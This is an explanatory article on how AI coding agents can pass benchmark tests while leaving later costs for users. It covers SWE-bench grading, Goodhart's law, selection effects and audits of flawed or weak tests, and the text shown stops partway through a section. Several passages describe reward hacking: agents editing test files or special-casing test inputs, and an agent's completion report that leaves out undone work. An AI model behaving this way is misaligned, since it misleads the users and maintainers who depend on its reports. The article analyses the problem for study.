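# How AI coding agents can pass a benchmark and leave costs that users notice later

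## What does it mean for a coding agent to finish a task?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and decides when to hand in its work. The companies that build these agents train and compare them largely by running tests on the code they write, and the agents report a task complete on similar grounds. Tests run at one moment, but people may use the software for years. Code can pass every test when the agent hands it in and still crash for a customer three weeks later, or force a programmer to make the same correction in two places. A later cost is any loss that occurs after someone has graded or accepted the work.

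### From request to hand-in

A coding agent usually starts with a request in ordinary language. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for one widely used agent, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. The model itself can only produce text, so a program called the harness gives it tools for searching a project, editing files and running commands. The harness feeds each tool's output back to the model, which then chooses the next action. If asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run them, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. A longer task can take dozens of such actions.

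A coding agent's loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of asking for another tool, as Anthropic explains to developers. Technically, that is all "finished" means. Ordinarily, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when it judges the task complete or needs more information, and the user then checks the result by hand. The user can also set a stopping condition, which a second model checks each time the agent tries to stop. Anthropic recommends conditions that a machine can verify, such as the number of tests passed. Tests therefore often determine when an agent stops, before anyone uses them to grade it.

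Most professional code is kept in a repository, a folder that holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a written report with a discussion thread. To resolve the issue, someone creates a parallel version of the code called a branch, edits it, and opens a pull request. GitHub hosts many of these projects, and its *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. Reviewers comment on the changes line by line while automated checks run on them. Merging the pull request means accepting its changes into the project's main code.

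Maintainers make that decision and look after the code afterwards. They can ask for revisions or refuse the change. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, advises contributors to respect a refusal because maintainers have to live with the decision longer than the contributor will.

Agents now follow this routine much as human contributors do. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes the steps for GitHub's agent, Copilot. After a user assigns it an issue, Copilot creates a branch and opens a draft pull request. As it works, it adds its changes and updates the description with status messages. At the end, it posts a "Copilot finished work" event and requests a review. That event is a completion claim, the agent's own statement that the requested work is done. Copilot posts it before the reviewer has read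 the finished change.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the project on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, an algebra library. One of SymPy's functions crashed on (2*x)/(x-1), and the test calls the function with that expression and checks that it returns the correct formula. A pass is solid evidence that the function works on that input. How far that evidence extends to other inputs depends on the function's internal logic, which the test does not check. Many projects run their tests automatically on every proposed change, partly to catch regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it.

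### How a benchmark grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used this routine to build a benchmark for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests from those files before and after applying the developers' fix, and discarded any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

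The two runs also determine which tests are used for grading. Tests that failed without the fix and passed with it go on a fail-to-pass list, which represents the behaviour the issue asked for. Tests that passed both times go on a pass-to-pass list, which represents the behaviour the fix was supposed to leave alone.

The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the developers' fix. It does not receive the tests that will grade it. What it hands in is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The grading program then works through these steps:

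1. It restores the repository to its state just before the developers' fix and installs the software.
2. It adds the developers' tests.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit, the program tries to repair its formatting, and a second failure scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the developers' pull request had edited.
5. It compares the results with the two lists. Every test on both must pass, and a missing test counts as a failure.

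The benchmark marks each task as resolved or not resolved, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that half a bug fix, a complete fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count as not resolved.

This rule is strict, but it covers a fairly small sample of behaviour. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so typically a single test checks whether the patch does what the issue asked. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the files that the original pull request edited, so a patch could break a feature tested elsewhere in the repository and still count as resolved. Nobody reads the patch. Jimenez and colleagues present the freedom to depart from the developers' solution as an advantage. That is reasonable, because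 a good fix can look quite different from the one the project adopted, but it also means that a clumsy fix can pass.

The benchmark also tests only one change at a time. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* that SWE-bench starts every task from the developers' code, even when the agent has already patched the same project in an earlier task. An agent therefore never has to build on its own earlier work, and any extra work its patch would create for the next person cannot affect the score.

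Later benchmarks have kept the basic design. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for fairness. SWE-Bench Pro uses longer tasks, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the same requirement that a solution pass new tests without breaking existing functionality. Some tests reject correct patches, and others accept incomplete ones. Even if every verdict were correct, the pass rate would still be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good software that people want. It is therefore subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems are selected or rewarded for it.

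### Four senses of "done"

Suppose a small company sells an invoicing program, and a user opens an issue asking for a button that lets customers download their invoice list as a CSV file (a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open). The issue also says that the download should apply whatever filters are set on the screen and that the help page should mention the new button.

The program already has a function that selects which invoices to show on the screen and treats an unpaid invoice as overdue after 30 days. The agent copies about forty lines of that function into a new export function instead of calling the original. To write the column headings, the new code reads the field names from the first invoice in the list, which works only if the list isn't empty.

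**The agent says so.** The agent reports that CSV export is in place and working. The same model wrote both the code and the report, and the report is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The agent generated one file from three sample invoices and looked at it. It left out the help page and did not mention this in its report. A user would notice the omission immediately by comparing the report with the issue, but many users will not do so.

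**The visible tests pass.** Visible tests are those the agent can read or run while it works, including the project's existing suite and any tests the agent writes. The existing suite passes because the agent changed no old behaviour. The agent adds two tests, which both export the three sample invoices, and these pass too. An agent's own tests tend to miss the same cases as its code. If it overlooked the empty list when writing the function, it will probably overlook it again when writing the tests.

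**The held-out tests pass.** A grader keeps held-out tests from the agent and uses them only to judge the result. Suppose one of them exports the list for a customer who has no invoices yet, and checks that the file contains only headings. The new function tries to read the first item of the empty list and crashes. In a benchmark, the grader discovers this within minutes. The company has no grader, only a completion claim and a clean test run. A silent miss is a task that an agent hands in as complete but that fails its held-out tests without anyone being told.

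If whoever wrote the held-out tests didn't think to test an empty list, the same code counts as resolved, and it crashes when the first new customer presses the button. The copied lines pass in either case because the copy behaves exactly like the original during grading.

**The user can rely on the result and extend it.** This takes time to establish. In the third week, a new customer presses the button and gets an error page. In September, the company decides that invoices become overdue after 14 days, and a programmer changes the rule in the original function. The tests pass and the screen is right, but the export still applies the 30-day rule. Nobody notices until the end of the quarter, when an accountant finds that the exported file doesn't match the screen. The programmer then spends an afternoon tracking down a forgotten second copy of the rule. A maintainer who read the pull request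 carefully would probably have spotted the duplication before merging.

A task can be finished in one of these senses without being finished in the earlier ones. An agent can claim completion while visible tests are failing. A patch can also fail a held-out test and still serve the user well, for instance when the test requires the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned, as in an example from OpenAI.

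### The kinds of later cost

The export feature is small, but it has room for most of what can go wrong after hand-in:

- Undetected error: the crash on an empty invoice list.
- Regression: to suit the export, the agent might have altered a shared date format, and the monthly reminder emails would then print the wrong dates.
- Missing deliverable: the help page.
- Maintenance: the second copy of the overdue rule, which somebody has to find and keep in step with the first.
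- Review time: the hours a maintainer spends reading the change, querying it and sending it back.
- Security and speed: a customer name that begins with an equals sign, which a spreadsheet may run as a formula, or an export that loads every invoice into memory and stalls on an account with 300,000 of them.

Programmers called the maintenance problem "technical debt" long before there were coding agents. The metaphor goes back to Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. Cunningham's team grew the product from a working prototype and rewrote its mature sections many times, which he called consolidation. He saw skipping consolidation as the serious danger. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds development if programmers promptly repay it by rewriting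 the code. Until then, every minute they spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough of it can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

Cunningham was describing code that may work and that the customer may find completely acceptable, rather than software that fails. Apart from the crash, the invoice export fit that description well on the day it was merged.

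*Managing Technical Debt*, a later article in *Communications of the ACM*, extends the term beyond first-time code and describes some reasons for taking on debt as good. Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, warns that the comparison with a loan can mislead, because shortcuts stop saving time much sooner than people expect, within weeks rather than months. Technical debt now means future work caused by a change that meets an immediate need but makes later changes harder.

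For coding agents, Pan and colleagues distinguish two sources of such work. One is code debt, which is code that passes the current task's tests but is harder to build on, as with the duplicated overdue rule. The other is the inherited test failure, a test of earlier work that already fails when the next task starts. The empty-list crash becomes an inherited failure as soon as another agent starts on the invoicing program's next feature without being asked to repair the export. Better-structured code would deal with the duplicated rule, but to deal with the crash, somebody has to catch the failing test before the next task begins.

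## Why does selecting for a measured score leave unmeasured costs behind?

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began setting targets for the money supply, which looked easier to manage. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he remarked that a stable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and had only limited observations to support it. His conference paper, which he republished in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*,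 was mostly about Britain's troubled attempt to run a new system of monetary control.

The better-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the spread of audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart later gave two reasons for the collapse. People change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities who set it like to show success, so they may overlook manipulation. Both reasons could apply to a company that trains a coding agent on tests and then advertises its pass rate. But a score can mislead even when nobody has a motive to distort it.

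### Four ways for a score and its goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its basic setup, someone wants to achieve a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so they keep the options that score above some threshold on M. For a coding agent, G might be how well a patch serves its users over the years, and M might be the patch's test score.

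The regressional variant of Goodhart's law requires only an imperfect measure. A patch can score well because it is good or because the tests happen to not cover its weaknesses, so picking the highest-scoring patches selects for both.

In the extremal variant, selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. When programmers write patches in the ordinary way, the ones that pass more tests are usually better. But an agent that keeps rewriting a function until the last test passes may end up with a special case for each test, and that code can be worse than an earlier version that failed one test. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than the gauge was built to measure.

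The causal variant occurs when someone changes a measure that was only correlated with the goal. Suppose the best-tested parts of the invoicing program have the fewest bugs because the most careful programmers wrote both the code and the tests. If the company then tells an agent to double the number of tests everywhere, the extra tests won't bring a matching increase in care. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to score well may learn to write longer answers that are no better.

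In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own objective. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can edit the test file, or write code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak for such strategies and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Coding agents are now strong enough to use these strategies, and *SpecBench* (2026) includes examples of deliberate exploits.

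### How much of a winning score is luck?

The regressional case is simple enough to work out in numbers. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error both average zero, vary by the same amount, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are independent of each other. A patch with a quality of zero is simply an average patch. If a patch scores 2, how good should its user expect it to be?

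The answer is 1. Quality and error have identical distributions, so nothing in the total indicates which of them contributed more, and on average each contributed half. The general rule is:

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The fraction is one half when quality and error have equal variances. It rises to nine tenths with a more thorough test suite, whose error has one ninth the variance of quality.

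Suppose a program generates many patches for the same task and keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives every value in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) of quality.

| Attempts | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if the program could choose by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
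| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Here, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts gives a much better result than choosing one at random, and the result keeps improving as attempts are added. But the amount by which the score overstates quality also grows, from zero to more than two standard deviations, and that excess comes from whatever the tests didn't measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes"). Both are right. Anyone who knows how noisy the tests are can shrink each score by the right fraction and get an estimate of quality that isn't inflated. If the patches faced different tests, this can change which one wins. A score of 3 on the noisy suite implies a quality of 1.5, while a score of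 2 on the thorough suite implies 1.8. But if every patch faced the same suite, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the same lucky patch still wins.

Many coding benchmarks record only whether a patch passed, so luck here means that a wrong patch passes the tests. Suppose that out of every 100 attempts at a task, 20 are correct, 5 are wrong but pass anyway, and 75 fail. If a program keeps trying until a patch passes, that patch will be correct 80% of the time (20 out of 25). Allowing 300 attempts instead of 3 makes the program more likely to find a passing patch, but doesn't make that patch more likely to be correct. On a harder task, where only 1 attempt in 100 is correct and 5 are still wrong but pass, the passing patch will be correct 17% of the time (1 out of 6).

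*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) proves that when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, accuracy has an upper limit that more attempts can't raise. Its experiments used coding tasks, but the limit applies to any such checker. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier study of repeated attempts, found that unit tests sometimes accept wrong code and reject correct code, because they check only the code's external behavior and do so less thoroughly than a proof checker would.

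### When more selection makes things worse

In the table, the winner's quality rises more slowly than its score but never falls. With different errors, quality can fall. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand special-cases the tests and gets a perfect score, while ordinary attempts never do better than 95%. Extra attempts then mostly raise the chance of selecting a bad, special-cased patch, from about 1% with 10 attempts to 63% with 1,000 and more than 99% with 5,000.

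*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely.

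The relationship between error and quality also matters. If tailoring code to the tests tends to make it worse, error rises as quality falls. If error also varies much more than quality, a higher score can predict lower quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works towards a theory that covers such cases without assuming that error and quality are independent.

The 2022 scaling experiments produced this kind of reversal. The researchers used a "gold" model in place of human judgement and trained a second model to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the imitation. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this pattern to software, where the work can eventually get worse while its score improves. The gold standard was itself a model, though, so the experiments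 are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak would lie for a coding agent.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. If it improves and then declines, the best place to stop selecting is the turning point, which nobody can find from the score alone.

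### Where the neglected work goes

The errors described so far come from choosing among finished patches. A separate economic theory is about how the work gets done, and it helps explain why documentation and upkeep in particular might suffer.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from one worker but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity. If teachers have to divide limited hours between the two, a teacher who spends an hour on curiosity gives up bonus money that an hour on basic skills could have earned.

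In a simple version of the model, with one measured task, one unmeasured task and a perfectly accurate measure, the best bonus for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 2 and d is one half, the best bonus is 2 rather than 3. A noisy measure and a worker who dislikes risk reduce it further. If the two kinds of work help each other, d is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus.

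In the model, it can also be best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a building contractor whose speed is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the client. If the contractor finds both equally tiring per hour, even a tiny bonus for speed will lead them to spend every hour on speed. A fixed fee works better, provided that the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the client asks.

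Holmstrom and Milgrom's closest case to software is a worker who uses and maintains an asset whose changing value nobody can measure. If the employer owns the asset, they recommend a fixed wage, because a bonus for output would lead the worker to neglect upkeep. A contractor who owns the asset can safely work for a large bonus, because the contractor bears the loss from any neglect. Like the employee, a coding agent works on an asset of this kind, the codebase, without owning it.

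*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI, with the developer as employer and the AI as worker. Part of the attraction is that an AI's performance metric is unusually transparent. Some of the model's assumptions carry over better than others:

- **A single pool of attention.** An agent does have a limited budget of text and actions for each task, so writing the help page can compete with fixing a test. But users can raise the budget, and many easy tasks don't use it up.
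- **A worker who dislikes effort and wants pay.** A language model gets no wage and doesn't tire. Training has a similar effect, because it makes whatever behaviour preceded a high reward more common. If the reward counts only tests, an agent gains nothing by writing the help page.
- **Some good work without a bonus.** Models learn from large amounts of human code, including tidy code, and from instructions to be thorough. They may keep some of those habits even when no test rewards them.

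It is also unclear whether d is positive for coding agents. A clear structure could help an agent pass the tests on a long task, where it has to read and extend its own code, but that advantage mostly disappears on a short task.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things an objective omits, setting aside the worker's motives. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and a shared limit means the attributes can't all increase forever. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could still raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the objective includes, so the optimisation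 would not have settled.

They also give conditions under which people's welfare ends up below any given level. Trade-offs must eventually become harmful in every direction, and at least one attribute left out of the score must be able to fall far enough.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes. The total benefit is the sum of the attributes' values, and the sum of the squares of those values can be at most 100. The same arithmetic works for a program. Suppose its attributes are tested behaviour, speed, readability and documentation, none of which can fall below zero, and a benchmark counts only the first two.

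| Stage | Tested behaviour, speed | Readability, documentation | Benchmark score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The benchmark score rises throughout. The total benefit also rises at first, which is why the early results of optimising a proxy can look encouraging, but the benefit then falls below where it began.

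A coding agent fits this model only loosely. The robot never stops optimising, whereas an agent usually stops once the tests pass. The robot's score can always improve when a counted attribute does, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and an agent that has reached that limit gains nothing by making the code less or more readable. Some quality also takes no extra effort, since a clear variable name is as quick to write as a confusing one. The theorem is therefore most relevant to long training runs and to tests that are hard to satisfy within the budget, and it is weak evidence that a particular patch will be messy.

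### Costs that arrive after the grade

These models mostly leave out when a cost arrives, which matters a great deal for software. Suppose a fully working feature would save its users 10 hours, and a patch delivers a share of that benefit equal to its pass rate. Patch A passes all the tests but later requires 6 hours of repairs and awkward changes, while Patch B passes 95% of them and later requires 1 hour.

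| | Benefit | Later cost | Net value | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 10 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| Patch B | 9.5 hours | 1 hour | 8.5 hours | 2 |

Anyone choosing by score picks A, even though it is worth less than half as much as B. Under SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule, B would count as unresolved and get no credit.

B can still be worth more than A when the user gives later hours less weight. If a later hour counts as half an hour now, A is worth 7 and B is worth 9. A is worth more only if a later hour counts for less than a tenth of a present one. The weaker assumption is that benefit is proportional to the pass rate. If the 5% of tests that B fails include the one that checks whether customers can log in, B may be worth nothing, and the score then ranks the two patches correctly.

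But why wouldn't the user notice the extra five hours and choose B? Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces this classification to Phillip Nelson's work in 1970. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they buy. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repair is a common example, because even if the car runs well afterwards, the owner may not know whether it needed the new part.

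The CSV export had qualities of all three kinds. The company could see at delivery that the button existed and the tests passed. It learned about the crash on an empty list only by experience. The duplicated overdue rule was closer to a credence quality. Even after the afternoon of repairs, the owner of a small company might not know whether patch B would have avoided them or whether software just needs that much upkeep, because nobody gets to see what repairs patch B would have needed.

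The category depends on the buyer as well as the code. For a maintainer who inspects the change before merging it, the duplicated rule is a search quality. But inspection takes time, and people often use agents to save time. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that customers can still worry about an expert's work after the repair is finished and paid for. Much of the literature they review concerns experts who exploit customers' ignorance, but the problem can arise even when coding agents don't deceive anyone. If buyers compare agents by what they can see at delivery, agents that do well on visible qualities will win customers whether or not their code costs more later.

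### Training, choosing and steering

A test score can influence a patch in several ways, and it is useful to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

Developers can train a model on the score by having it attempt many tasks and adjusting it so that behaviour that led to passing tests becomes more common. The model carries any bad habits it learns into later tasks, including those without tests. The 2022 reward-model experiments included this kind of training, and the multitask model fits it best.

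People can also select by score without changing any model. A company might pick the top agent on a leaderboard, or a program might generate 50 patches and keep the one that scores best. The top score may be partly due to the luck described in the table. A fresh set of tests will reveal much of that luck, because a patch that got lucky on one set is unlikely to be equally lucky on another. But fresh tests won't reveal a cost that neither set measures, such as duplicated code.

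An agent can also optimize for the score within a single task, by editing its code until the visible tests pass. This requires no special training and no competing patches to choose from. A user makes the pass rate the agent's target by telling it to continue until every test passes.

Researchers can separate these effects by removing one at a time. Hiding the tests while an agent works keeps them from steering it but leaves the habits it learned in training. Taking a random attempt instead of the best one removes selection among attempts. In ordinary use, the effects combine. For example, a developer may train a model on tests, release the version with the best benchmark result, and run it in a loop that stops when the tests pass.

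### When a score stays useful, and when Goodhart isn't needed

Tests are still useful. In the regressional example, picking the highest-scoring patch was always better than picking at random. A proxy is fairly safe when its errors are small, very large errors are rare and selection is mild. For example, choosing the best of three patches with a good test suite is unlikely to cause much trouble. A proxy is safer still when it covers nearly everything the user wants, as it might for a function that converts dates between two fixed formats. It is also safer when the unmeasured work supports the measured work, as when good structure makes the tests easier to pass.

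Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can restore the link between score and benefit. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the robot improves the rest. A project can do a little of this by forbidding an agent to edit the tests or touch unrelated files, though nobody has a simple way to hold readability constant. The other is for people to keep changing the objective so that it always covers what currently matters most. That works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Each new measure also becomes a target, and an agent that produces thousands of lines in an hour makes it harder for people to keep up.

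Many of these failures may have a simpler explanation than selection for the score. The agent may have failed to handle an empty invoice list because it didn't think of one, a mistake human programmers often make with no reward or selection involved. *SpecBench* found deliberate exploits less common than failures to make several features work together, and an agent could fail in that way simply because the task is hard. A gap between visible and held-out results isn't enough to establish that optimising the score caused the gap.

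The two explanations make different predictions. If inability is the only cause, hiding the visible tests from the same model should leave its held-out results about the same or make them worse, since it has lost some useful information. If the model was fitting its code to those tests, hiding them should improve its held-out results. Inability is also a poor explanation if more training on a score raises the score while independent measures of quality fall, because the model did better on those measures before.

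Inability and selection often both contribute. An agent may fail to handle an empty list correctly in one attempt out of ten because it lacks the ability to do so reliably. If the tests never try an empty list, a program that selects the highest-scoring of the ten attempts will pick the one with the bug whenever it does best on the other tests.

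## How far does a passing score overstate work that a project would accept?

Tests can accept broken or clumsy patches and reject good ones, so a pass rate can overstate or understate the share of work that a project would accept. Estimating the difference requires a new review of the patches or the tests, which several groups carried out in 2025 and 2026.

### Good work that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

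The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the agent has to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, take account of type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The developers' fix included a helper function named get_annotation, and their tests import it by that name, which isn't in the issue. An agent that solves the problem completely but gives its function a different name will fail. Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behaviour that the description left out. In one, the developers had fixed three bugs in a SymPy function with a single pull request. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

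The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, note that a sample chosen this way can show how grading goes wrong but can't give a rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 or so flawed tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's guide to how it runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Engineers can reasonably disagree about how much an agent should work out from the surrounding code, which may explain part of the difference.

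Even a 16% share of flawed tasks matters a lot near the top of the scale. An agent that solved all the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training. Such a model can pass an unfair test by recalling a name that does not appear in the issue.

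OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On Pro's 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

The second audit began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and searching the repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorts the flaws into four main types:

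- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

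Unlike the other flaws, which mostly make good work fail, low-coverage tests let bad work pass. The engineers and the agent-assisted review differed most over low coverage, which was the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the review. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that is too easy produces few failures to examine.

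If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The 80.3% pass rate would therefore include at least 10 broken tasks in every 100, or about a third of all the broken ones. The agent may have passed some of these because the tests check too little, and others by guessing correctly or reproducing a memorized solution. A rise from 70% to 80% on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become better at programming.

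VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, also found incorrect verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed. OpenAI's figure is similar, but OpenAI counted tasks rather than attempts, so the two figures don't directly confirm each other.

A pass rate can be accurate even when the tests misjudge individual patches, because working patches that fail can offset broken ones that pass. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 work. If the tests fail 10 of the working patches and pass 10 of the broken ones, the pass rate still matches the 60% that work, but a user who accepts the passing patches will find that one in six is broken.

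### Bad work that passes

False passes are harder to find than false failures, because developers have little reason to investigate a success. To find them, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran extra tests, written by a language model, on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The patches all came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. The model first wrote tests for the behaviour described in the issue, then added tests for related lines of code that the first ones had missed. Finally, it wrote deliberately wrong patches and added a test to catch each one that still passed.

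The extra tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or about 20%. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the average score dropped by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Pro's tasks are harder for agents, but its original tests were apparently no better at catching wrong answers.

One of the wrong patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. The issue concerned code that gives a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test tried only the password "secret", which was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. With those patches, someone whose settings file contained a password of digits without quotation marks would get an error.

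Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Most of the rest mishandled data types or boundary values. They had no category for correct patches, so their results don't show how often the new tests were wrong.

They checked the new tests for all 500 tasks for this problem and found 53 tasks in which a test required some peculiarity of the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 20% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the total. If the remaining tests are fair, 15% to 20% is a reasonable range for these agents.

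Wu and colleagues review another study, PatchDiff, which examined 877 passing patches from three systems. PatchDiff first ran all of the developers' available tests, not just those in the files that the original fix edited. This exposed 68 wrong patches (8%), which a benchmark could catch by running more of the tests it already has.

PatchDiff then generated new tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. It found suspicious differences in 260 patches, most of which the developers' tests had not caught. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches, judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Often an issue doesn't specify what the program should do with an unusual input. More tests can't resolve this, so in a real project the maintainer decides.

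### What maintainers would merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers to make that decision for its March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

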